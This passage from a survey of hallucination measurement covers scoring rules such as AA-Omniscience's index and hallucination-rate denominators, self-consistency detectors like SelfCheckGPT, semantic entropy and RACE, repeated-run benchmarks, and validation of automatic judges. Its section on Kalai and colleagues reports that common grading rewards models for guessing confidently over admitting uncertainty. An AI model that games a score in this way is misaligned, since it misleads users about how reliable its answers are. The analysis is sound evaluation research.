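index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

It ranges from −100 to 100, and partial answers and abstentions add nothing.

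Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed saturated questions and the 600 it had already published. It corrected other questions and added new ones. It also replaced the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.6 Luna and renamed the index "Net Score". Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Results also depend on the judge, as with FACTS Grounding. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores on several of its benchmarks after upgrading its graders in August.

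### The denominators of the hallucination rate

A "hallucination rate" on short questions is the number of wrong answers divided by something, but researchers divide by different things. The choice can reverse a ranking, as these rates calculated from Wei and colleagues' 2024 results on SimpleQA show:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Wrong / all questions | Wrong / attempted | Wrong / not right |
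|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 20% | 79% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 36% | 56% | 51% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 48% | 53% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 61% | 61% | 98% |

Claude 3 Haiku has the lowest rate over all questions and the highest over attempted ones. Dividing by all questions shows how often a user will receive a false answer. Dividing by attempted questions shows how far to trust an answer once the model has given one. Artificial Analysis divides by the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

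hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly among those it doesn't answer correctly. It can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 790 of 1,000 questions correctly and 120 wrongly, and declines 90. Its rate is 120/210, or 57%. If it then answers ten of the declined questions correctly, the rate becomes 120/200, or 60%, though it has made no new errors. The company's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so the ten extra correct answers would lower this model's overall score by 0.04 points.

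The term "hallucination rate" conveys little on its own, as OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows. The launch post first reported a rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within about three hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% on AA-Omniscience. The OpenAI and Artificial Analysis figures come from different tests, so they do not contradict each other, but readers cannot compare them without knowing each test's questions and denominator.

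### Accuracy and abstention in 2026 models

The 51% is the share of questions Astra answered wrongly out of those it did not answer correctly, rather than of all questions. It is for maximum reasoning effort on the original version of AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page gave an index of 43 or 44 for the next two effort settings. If the index at maximum effort was about the same, Astra answered about 62% of all questions correctly. It then answered 51% of the remaining 38% wrongly, or about 19% of all questions, and 62 − 19 gives an index of 43.

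The same arithmetic describes two other models on that version. Figures marked with a tilde are estimates from the published ones:

| Model (maximum effort) | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ~58% | ~39% | 92% | ~19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | ~62% | ~19% | 51% | ~43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | ~24% | ~73% | 43 |

Astra's accuracy was only four points higher than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of its gain on the index came from declining to answer questions that Sol would have answered wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about the same as Astra on the index, but with more right answers and more wrong ones.

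Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% right and a Net Score of 67. The model therefore answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is 13% of the questions it attempted and 57% of those it did not get right, which is its hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate was only 4%, but its Net Score was at most 64, the third-place score. It therefore answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly, and declined or only partly answered at least about a third.

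A low rate alone is not evidence of knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original version, at 1%, and the small LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest on version 1.1, at 8%.

### The argument that grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading encourages models to guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

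Kalai and colleagues argue that initial training on text produces some errors because certain facts follow no learnable pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays after this training. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but developers compare models on benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday therefore has a positive expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from a similar list of benchmarks.

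A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − c(1 − p)

Guessing pays if this is above zero, which means p(1 + c) > c, or

p > c / (1 + c)

| Penalty c | Guessing pays when confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
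| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues instead start from a confidence threshold, t. For a model to answer only when its confidence is above t, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be t / (1 − t). They pair a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.

SimpleQA's headline metric, the F-score, penalizes errors only weakly. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which simplifies to

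F = right / (right + wrong + ½ × not attempted)

An abstention therefore counts as half an error. As with F1@K, guessing raises the expected score when the model's confidence exceeds half its current score. For a model that scores 35%, the threshold is 17.5%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score encourages guessing and suggest a fixed penalty as an alternative.

AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, and its ranking of models depends on that choice. With a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12, or about −29. Gemini 4 Argon's score would be positive if it answered more than about 30% of the questions correctly.

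### Objections and replies

The argument establishes that guessing raises scores under common grading rules, but not how much of the guessing in released models results from those rules. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a version of the argument for general readers, evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A benchmark affects a model only through its developer's decisions, and these have differed. A developer that values abstention can train for it despite the incentive to guess. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, left three quarters of SimpleQA unanswered in 2024, when right-or-wrong grading was already the norm.

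Kalai and colleagues argue that a few specialized tests that penalize wrong answers have little influence compared with the many benchmarks that reward guessing. In their example, two models have the same knowledge, but the one that always guesses outscores the one that admits uncertainty on every right-or-wrong benchmark. They therefore want penalties for wrong answers in mainstream tests, including SWE-bench, which grades software repairs. Artificial Analysis has partly done this by giving AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers, 15% of the weight in its Intelligence Index, although two thirds of that share is for accuracy alone.

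Any penalty for wrong answers is somewhat arbitrary, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on how the answer is used. Kalai and colleagues accept this and propose stating the penalty in the prompt, so that a model can adjust to it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) repeats the argument and calls such tests "open rubric" evaluations. The AA-Omniscience prompt does not meet this standard, because it asks for confidence without specifying how much. A model that takes "confident" to mean 90% certain will decline questions on which it is 70% certain, even though answering them would raise its index.

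Penalties for wrong answers can also favor a model that answers nothing. On the original AA-Omniscience, a model that declined every question would have scored 0, which would have placed it fourth of 36 in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues reply that no real model came close to declining every question, since the lowest attempt rate was 42%. The objection is also weaker now because the top scores are far above zero.

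Search tools and reasoning help models find answers they would otherwise have to guess, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the grading rule still matters because the incentive to guess returns whenever search or reasoning fails to settle the question. They concede that their three categories are crude. The scheme penalizes a date that is wrong by a day as much as one that is wrong by a century, and it has no category for a useful partial answer such as "sometime in autumn".

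The threshold rule also assumes that a model can estimate its own confidence. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage along with each SimpleQA answer. Answers with higher stated confidence were more often right, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. An overconfident model will guess too often even when told the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose testing for this by asking the same questions under several stated thresholds and checking whether the model's accuracy and error rate change as they should.

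## Measuring whether answers agree across rewordings and repeated runs

A model that answers a short question correctly once may answer it differently when the user rewords it or asks again. Researchers can measure this variation without an answer key, because they only need to compare the model's answers with each other. The same method works across reasoning variants, such as thinking on and thinking off.

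### The agreement score

Suppose a model gives n answers, y₁ to yₙ, to one question. Agreement is the average similarity of all ordered pairs of answers:

agreement = (1 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ s(yᵢ, yⱼ), over all i ≠ j

Here s is a similarity score between 0 and 1. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*. The formula generalizes the measure that Elazar and colleagues applied to fill-in-the-blank phrasings.

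For example, a user asks four times where the painter Anne Redpath died, and the model answers "Edinburgh" three times and "London" once. Four answers make 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs. Each "Edinburgh" matches two others, so 6 pairs match. If s is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, agreement is 6/12, or 0.5. This is lower than the 75% share of "Edinburgh" answers because the "London" answer is in half of the pairs, and none of those match.

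Redpath did die in Edinburgh, so the same formula can be set beside accuracy:

| Four answers | Matching pairs | Agreement | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh four times | 12 of 12 | 1 | 100% |
| London four times | 12 of 12 | 1 | 0% |
| Edinburgh three times, London once | 6 of 12 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Edinburgh twice, London twice | 4 of 12 | 0.33 | 50% |
| Four different cities, including Edinburgh | 0 of 12 | 0 | 25% |

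A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 1 for agreement. Low agreement does limit accuracy, because two conflicting answers to a question with one right answer cannot both be correct.

The choice of s affects the score. "She was born in Glasgow" entails "She was born in Scotland", but not the reverse. An entailment measure gives this pair 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, which is why the formula covers ordered pairs. A measure that only penalizes contradictions would treat the two answers as fully consistent, and would also count "I don't know" as consistent with every answer. Raj and colleagues report that measures of meaning, such as entailment, match human judgments of consistency better than word overlap does.

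The rewordings also have to preserve the meaning of the question. Raj and colleagues have a language model write them by changing synonyms, word forms, sentence structure or conjunctions. One of their sample rewordings turns "too busy" into "busy", which slightly changes the question. Even a small change can alter the correct answer. For example, *The Simpsons* first aired as a short within another show on April 19, 1987, and as a half-hour program on December 17, 1989. If a rewording drops the detail that separates these two events, a model that correctly changes its answer will look inconsistent.

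### ParaRel and the effects of scale and retrieval

ParaRel, a test that Elazar and colleagues built in 2021, inserts facts from the database Wikidata into templates, and the model picks its answer from a fixed list for each relation. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, by Hagström and colleagues, found that some facts had more than one answer. For example, the dataset listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD. Removing such duplicates left 21,830 of the 23,097 facts, in 30 relations.

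Hagström and colleagues then used the cleaned set to test whether larger models agree with themselves more, and whether looking up documents helps. They compared sizes of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, with Atlas, a much smaller model that retrieves 20 Wikipedia passages before it answers:

| Model | Agreement | Accuracy on one phrasing | Right on every phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
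| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Atlas-base, 330 million, retrieval off | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Atlas-base, 330 million, retrieval on | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Atlas-large, 880 million, retrieval on | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

Making LLaMA nine times as large raised agreement by only four points. Atlas-base did slightly better than the largest LLaMA, though it has only about one two-hundredth as many parameters. It was right about 80% of facts in one standard phrasing, but was right in every phrasing for only 42%.

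Turning retrieval off lowered Atlas-base's agreement by 14 points, but the drop probably overstates the benefit of retrieval because the developers never adapted the model to work without documents. The comparison with LLaMA is also weak because the two models were trained on different data.

Hagström and colleagues also tested whether the remaining disagreement came from the retrieved passages. Rewording a query changed about half of the passages that Atlas-base retrieved, so they gave the model identical, relevant passages for every phrasing of a fact. Agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.79, which means about a fifth of pairs still disagreed. Identical but irrelevant passages lowered agreement to about 0.6 and accuracy to 0.42, so using the same passages helped only when they were relevant.

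Some of the disagreement came from the test itself. Certain templates produced awkward sentences, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". Some answer lists included overlapping options, such as "biology" and "science", but the test accepted only one. Other questions contained the answer, such as one about the maker of the Nokia N9. All three problems affected agreement in every model. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and filling in blanks suits BERT better than it suits a chatbot. But the problems with templates and answer lists apply equally to newer tests that generate questions automatically.

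### Disagreement as a sign of error

Several methods use disagreement between answers to detect hallucinations without an answer key. This relies on the assumption that a model will state a fact consistently if it has learned it and give varying answers if it is guessing.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced one such method, SelfCheckGPT, in 2023. It compares the model's main answer with several more sampled answers to the same question and measures how far they contradict it. An entailment model can make the comparison. If one of three samples clearly contradicts the main answer and the other two support it, the score is about one third.

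Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the same year, groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates

entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of each group. The original method estimates these shares from the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers, so it needs access to those probabilities. With simple counts and natural logarithms, four matching answers give 0, a three-to-one split gives 0.56, and four different answers give 1.39. "New York" and "New York City" fall into one group, so a difference in wording alone does not raise the score.

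Both methods compare only answers. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, show how this can mislead when a model reasons first. They asked a small DeepSeek reasoning model for the headquarters of the multinational company that Robert Smith founded. Three of its four answers were New York, so a majority vote would have returned New York, which is wrong. The partial agreement hid an inconsistency in the reasoning traces, which named four different companies, including Smith Barney, Ogilvy and "Smithson's Insurance".

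Their detector, RACE, therefore compares the reasoning as well. A separate language model with 8 billion parameters first shortens each trace to the steps that lead to the answer. RACE then adds four scores with equal weight:

- **Contradictions in the reasoning.** An entailment model measures how far the other samples' reasoning contradicts each step of the main reasoning. Steps that matter more to the answer get more weight.
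- **Variation in the answers.** This is a form of semantic entropy that also considers how similar the answers within each group are.
- **Fit between reasoning and answers.** The main reasoning should make the sampled answers predictable. If a language model that has read it is still uncertain about their wording, the score rises.
- **Abandoned ideas.** This is the share of names and other entities in the full trace that disappear from the shortened version.

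Wang, Su and colleagues tested the detectors on four question-answering datasets, with five extra samples per question. The results below are for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. Each number is the chance, in percent, that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so 50 is no better than a coin toss. SINdex is the answer-only measure that RACE uses as its second score:

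| Dataset | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | SINdex | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 55.3 | 70.0 | 78.2 | 81.0 |
| TriviaQA | 65.2 | 78.5 | 88.8 | 91.0 |
| NQ-Open | 51.0 | 65.5 | 72.5 | 76.3 |
| SQuAD | 80.3 | 57.0 | 79.2 | 77.4 |

RACE scored two to four points higher than SINdex on three datasets and lower on the fourth. Most of RACE's performance therefore came from information that the answers alone provided. In a test with a smaller model, generating and scoring the extra samples took about 49% more time than a single answer.

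Reasoning alone does not explain the older detectors' weak results. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored between 60 and 66 for six reasoning models and 81 for Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary model that answered directly. It scored 84 when the same Qwen model reasoned step by step before answering. Differences between the models, or in the form of their answers, may explain more of the gap than reasoning does.

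Comparing more text does not always help. A simple version that compared full reasoning traces scored only 66 on HotpotQA for QwQ-32B. Traces often contain ideas that the model tries and drops, so two traces can differ widely even when both reach the right answer through sound reasoning.

All of these detectors can miss a mistake that the model makes every time. If a model has learned a popular misconception, its samples will agree and its semantic entropy will be zero. RACE has the same weakness when every trace starts from the same false premise. The detectors also raise false alarms when a question has several right answers, or when one sample is "Glasgow" and another is "Scotland". This pattern fits Agnimo and colleagues' finding that the link between variation and hallucination changes with the task and the model. Wang, Su and colleagues labeled only the final answers as right or wrong,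 so their results do not show whether RACE can find false statements in reasoning that ends in a right answer.

### Requiring success every time

Requiring a model to match an answer key on every attempt catches mistakes it makes consistently, which checking only for agreement would miss. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to questions that are easy for people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

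The benchmark, from Google, has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image but require the same skill. The right answer can differ between variants, so the agreement formula would not work. Original questions were kept only if at least three of four people solved them without tools. On those questions, 90.8% of people's answers were right, and they typically took about a minute.

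Each model answers every question six times. The score for one question is the chance that four of these runs, drawn at random, are all correct. If c of the six were correct, this is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from c. With five correct runs, the score is 5/15, or one third. The family score multiplies the scores for the four questions, so a model that gets 23 of its 24 runs right scores only 0.33 for that family.

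These are the results for the top five of the 18 models, in percent, with two others for comparison:

| Model | One try | At least one of four runs right | All four runs right | Whole family right, four runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
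| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The top five models are right 96% to 98% of the time on one try but average 85.8% for whole families. Much of this drop occurs because a model must get all four questions in a family right. If a model always answered 97% of questions correctly and always failed the rest, with the failures spread at random across families, it would get 0.97⁴ of families right, or about 88.5%. If each of the 16 runs for a family instead had an independent 3% chance of failure, the figure would be 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The actual average is much closer to 88.5%, so the leading models' failures are concentrated on particular questions.

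GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case of repeated errors. It failed 2.2% of single tries and failed all four runs on 2.1% of questions, so almost all its errors came from questions it got wrong every time. Running it again would rarely help, and a detector based on disagreement would catch these errors only if the wrong answers differed. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from questions a model never got right in six runs, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time.

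A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than chance to fail the others in its family. Kelly and colleagues take this as evidence that models usually have the skill but do not apply it reliably. However, different models often fail the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three questions had 11 failed runs in total. That question was evidently harder for models than the other three, even though human reviewers had found the task logic consistent. The family score therefore reflects differences in difficulty within a family as well as unreliability.

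More reasoning raised the family scores of some models. Gemini 4 Carbon's rose from 63.1% at low effort to 80.5% at high effort. Its score on mathematical and algorithmic families rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on vision families only from 66.8% to 69.9%. But Gemini 4 Neon scored one point higher at low effort than at its highest setting, a difference within the margin of error.

These results are weak evidence about factual recall, because most questions test perception and simple reasoning, and 73% of wrong answers were errors in reading an image. The category closest to factual knowledge, recognizing that something never happened or does not exist, has only 12 questions. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, so failure rates are higher than on easy questions in general. Refusals also count as failures, and without that rule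 Claude Opus 5.5's family score would be 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

### Asking chatbots the same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested consistency on questions closer to ordinary use. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its fact checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that there were five models. They then annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

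Consistency was one of five criteria, alongside factuality, transparency, timeliness and civic responsibility. Full Fact defines it as giving "materially the same answer" over time and when the question is asked in different ways. People judge whether the meaning is the same, so they can ignore harmless changes in wording that would lower an automatic score.

Models answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic subjects. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Other problems were more common. Chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Such answers can stay the same from day to day and still mislead readers.

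An earlier trial had worse results. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that multiple models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after the charity had published articles about them. The better results in October do not show that the models improved, because the trial concentrated on false claims while the later study also included routine factual questions.

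The October study used only 22 questions, centered on British public life, so it cannot give a general rate of inconsistency. Changes in answers are also hard to interpret because a policy or an official figure can change within ten weeks, in which case a model should change its answer. When the facts stay the same, an answer could still change because of random sampling, an update to the model or, for a chatbot that searches the web, different search results. Asking each question many times on the same day would show how much of the variation comes from sampling alone.

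## Tests of the scoring methods against human labels and planted errors

Automatic scorers make mistakes, so researchers test them by comparing their verdicts with human labels, or by planting errors in correct answers and checking whether the score falls. Human labels cover the errors that models really make, but annotators are expensive and sometimes wrong. Researchers know where the planted errors are, but these may not resemble natural ones.

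### Balanced accuracy and the limits of correlation

Plain accuracy flatters a scorer when errors are rare. If 90 of 100 answers are grounded, a scorer that passes everything is 90% accurate, although it catches no errors. Balanced accuracy corrects for this:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of bad answers flagged + share of good answers passed)

A scorer that passes every answer gets a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0% + 100%) = 50%, the same as a coin toss. Balanced accuracy requires a cutoff to turn scores into verdicts, but AUROC, the measure used for RACE, does not. AUROC is the chance that a bad answer gets a worse score than a good one.

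Many earlier studies instead reported how well a scorer's averages for whole systems correlated with human averages. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) argues that such correlations are weak evidence of how well a scorer judges single answers. Suppose systems A, B and C each write 100 summaries, of which 10, 20 and 30 contain errors. A scorer also flags 10, 20 and 30 summaries, but none of the ones it flags contain errors. Its counts correlate perfectly with the human counts, but it misses all 60 bad summaries and flags 60 of the 240 good ones. Its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0% + 75%) = 37.5%. It would rank the three systems correctly but would not help choose the best of several drafts.

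### Agreement with human labels

Honovich and colleagues converted 11 existing datasets to a single format, in which a text is either consistent with its source or not. The datasets cover summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases. These are the average AUROC values for some of the methods, leaving out two datasets that overlap with SummaC's training data:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
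| Average of the three methods below | 86.0 |
| Entailment model with 11 billion parameters | 81.5 |
| SummaC (entailment, sentence by sentence) | 81.4 |
| Q² (questions and answers) | 80.7 |
| BERTScore | 71.4 |
| Word overlap | 63.8 |

Combining the three best methods helped because they made different mistakes. All three did worse when the source was longer than about 200 tokens. They also missed small errors in otherwise correct sentences, such as a claim that "philately" is a French word when, according to the source, it is the English version of one.

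The human labels were often wrong where the scorers failed. Honovich and colleagues examined 80 examples that all three methods had misclassified and found labeling errors in 35 of them. They found ten errors in a random sample of 100, so even a perfect scorer would disagree with roughly a tenth of the labels.

LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark that accompanies *MiniCheck*, combines ten newer datasets. Most of its claims come from recent language models, and none contains planted errors. Annotators labeled each sentence as supported or unsupported by a document. The MiniCheck models beat earlier specialized scorers by 4 to 10 percentage points without first splitting sentences into atomic claims.

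In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on harder cases. They ran five popular detectors, including GPT-4o as a judge, on summaries that ten language models had written of the same passages. They kept the passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then labeled summaries of these passages, producing a set of 660.

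The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was below chance at 45%. These figures are partly a result of how the summaries were selected, because if five detectors split three to two on a summary, at least two must be wrong. The prompt also affects accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 79.5% for GPT-4o with the FaithJudge prompting method, compared with 56.3% for the simple prompt that Bao and colleagues used. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 84.0% at high reasoning effort. The later test used 75 articles instead of 66, but the extra articles are unlikely to explain a gap of 23 points.

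FaithBench also gives a real example of unreliable verdicts producing good rankings. Vectara, which employs many of the benchmark's developers, uses an automatic detector to rank models by hallucination rate on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard's order for the ten models has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the order based on human labels. Yet HHEM-2.1, Vectara's own detector, had a balanced accuracy of only 56% on the individual summaries.

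### Planting errors in correct text

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, proposed five conditions that a factuality metric should meet and tested ten metrics against them. The first is that the score should track the number of errors. To test this, they planted wrong names, wrong pronouns, negated verbs and opposite adjectives in reference summaries, then correlated the number of errors with the score. The word-overlap measures ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L often failed and sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more errors. Metrics based on questions and answers generally did better, but their results depended heavily on how the questions were generated.

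*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes two later tests. For BUMP (2023), people wrote 889 pairs of news summaries that differ by a single error. A metric is consistent on this test if it scores the faulty summary below the correct one. That is easier than separating correct summaries from faulty ones across different articles. Suppose an error lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.8 for one article and from 0.5 to 0.4 for another. The metric is consistent, but it scores the first article's faulty summary (0.8) above the second article's correct one (0.5). In BUMP, the metrics that separated summaries best were not always the most consistent.

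FBI (2024) tests judge models on 2,400 corrupted answers in 22 categories, some of which concern factual accuracy. On average, the judges missed the drop in quality in more than half the cases. They did better when they had a reference answer.

### Five levels of error

BUMP and FBI test whether a scorer notices an error. Gharsallah and colleagues also tested whether scores fall steadily as errors accumulate. They took 100 questions from Google's Natural Questions dataset, each with a reference answer of 250 to 700 characters, and made five versions of each answer:

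1. A language model paraphrases the reference answer, which gives the correct version, A0.
2. A parser marks the phrases that carry facts, such as dates, quantities and objects. The program drops phrases that share words with the question.
3. A language model ranks the remaining phrases by importance, and the program keeps the top ones, for example the top 80%.
4. The program divides these into four groups, each with a mix of important and minor facts.
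5. A language model replaces one group at a time with plausible but wrong details. Each version keeps the earlier errors, so A1 has the fewest and A4 the most.

One answer states that Americans celebrate the adoption of the Declaration of Independence on July 4, 1776. In A1 the date changes to August 5, 1776, and in A2 the year changes to 1781. A3 describes the federal holiday as "an unofficial event", and A4 states that the colonies gained independence from Spain.

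As a check on the planted errors, a human expert wrote versions of 20 of the answers at the same five levels. Two evaluators judged whether the expert's version or the automatic one better fitted the intended level, without knowing which was which. Excluding level A0, 82.5% of the 80 comparisons were ties. The average score was 0.125 on a scale from −1 (expert better) to +1 (program better). Its lower confidence limit was 0.025, above the threshold of −0.1 that Gharsallah and colleagues had set for calling the program no worse than the expert. However, the two evaluators agreed barely more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The check therefore shows that the automatic errors were hard to tell from the expert's in quality, but not that people can reliably place an answer on the five-level scale.

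Gharsallah and colleagues compared three kinds of scorer. Judge models received the question, the reference answer and a rubric, and gave a grade from 1 to 5. RAGAS, a widely used toolkit, had GPT-4o mini split the answer and the reference into claims and compare them. A cheaper variant used an open-weight model to split the text and an entailment model to compare the claims. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores fall in a straight line as errors increase, and Kendall's tau measures whether they are in the right order. A perfect scorer would get −1 on both:

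| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with rubric | Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Judge with rubric | Phi-4 (14 billion) | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Judge with rubric | Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion) | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Judge with rubric | Gemma 3 (4 billion) | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Judge with rubric | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| Judge with rubric | Prometheus 2 (7 billion) | −0.62 | −0.70 |
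| RAGAS | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claims and entailment | Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Claims and entailment | Gemma 3 (12 billion) | −0.82 | −0.96 |

The claim-based methods did better than every judge. A difference between models does not explain this, because Llama 3.3 did better as a claim splitter than as a judge. But the test suits claim-based methods, since they count facts and each level changes another group of facts. RAGAS scores fell from 1 to about 0.2, close to the share of facts that the program left unchanged. A judge that gives the lowest grade to any answer with many errors cannot distinguish A3 from A4, though some uses do not require that distinction.

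Error counts can also miss what matters to the user. All five versions of the answer about who breaks a tie in the US Senate name the vice president, and the planted errors are in article numbers and dates. Other answers contradict themselves, so a scorer could notice the error without checking facts. One attributes a song to Henry Bishop and then states that Foster composed it. The experiments date from 2025 and used judges with at most 70 billion parameters, so they do not show how well current leading models would judge.

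### Judges that think before they grade

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested 14 newer models as detectors. Their benchmark, HaluCheck, has about 42,000 pairs of correct and corrupted texts in English and Chinese. The texts include Wikipedia passages, answers to factual questions, records of AI agents using tools, and descriptions of people, places and events that do not exist. Three models from different companies planted the errors, and all three had to approve each example. When judging whether a text contained a hallucination, the detectors could answer yes, no or uncertain, and an answer of uncertain counted as half right.

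On English passages about real subjects, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at 85%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 82%. GPT-5.4 scored 71% and Qwen3-8B 54%, barely above chance. Finding the exact error was harder, and GPT-5.4 scored 43 out of 100 on that task. On agent records in English, no model exceeded 73%.

Qiu and colleagues then compared five Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. With thinking on, the models were better at locating and correcting errors in real passages. In one case, a model recalled that webOS belongs to LG and that Samsung televisions use Tizen, and so found a planted error that it had missed with thinking off. On the invented subjects, recall (the share of hallucinations that a detector catches) rose and the share of "uncertain" verdicts fell.

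The improvement on real passages is better evidence that thinking helps a judge than the rise in recall on invented subjects. Half of the real passages are correct, whereas the invented set contains no true entries, so flagging an entry there is never wrong. Recall also counts an uncertain verdict as half a detection, so it rises by ten points if thinking turns 20 of 100 uncertain verdicts into flags. Gemini 3.1 Pro was uncertain about 93.2% of the English entries and flagged the other 6.8%, so its recall was only 53.4% even though it never accepted an invented subject as real. Qwen3-8B had a recall of 95.9%, but its near-chance accuracy on real passages suggests that it labels most texts false.

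A model's knowledge limits how much thinking can help. Web search generally helped the Qwen3 models more than thinking did. Across the 14 models, those that made fewer factual errors in their own Chinese descriptions were also better at locating planted errors, with a correlation of 0.83. A judge is therefore likely to miss errors about subjects outside its knowledge.

### Answers that reason first

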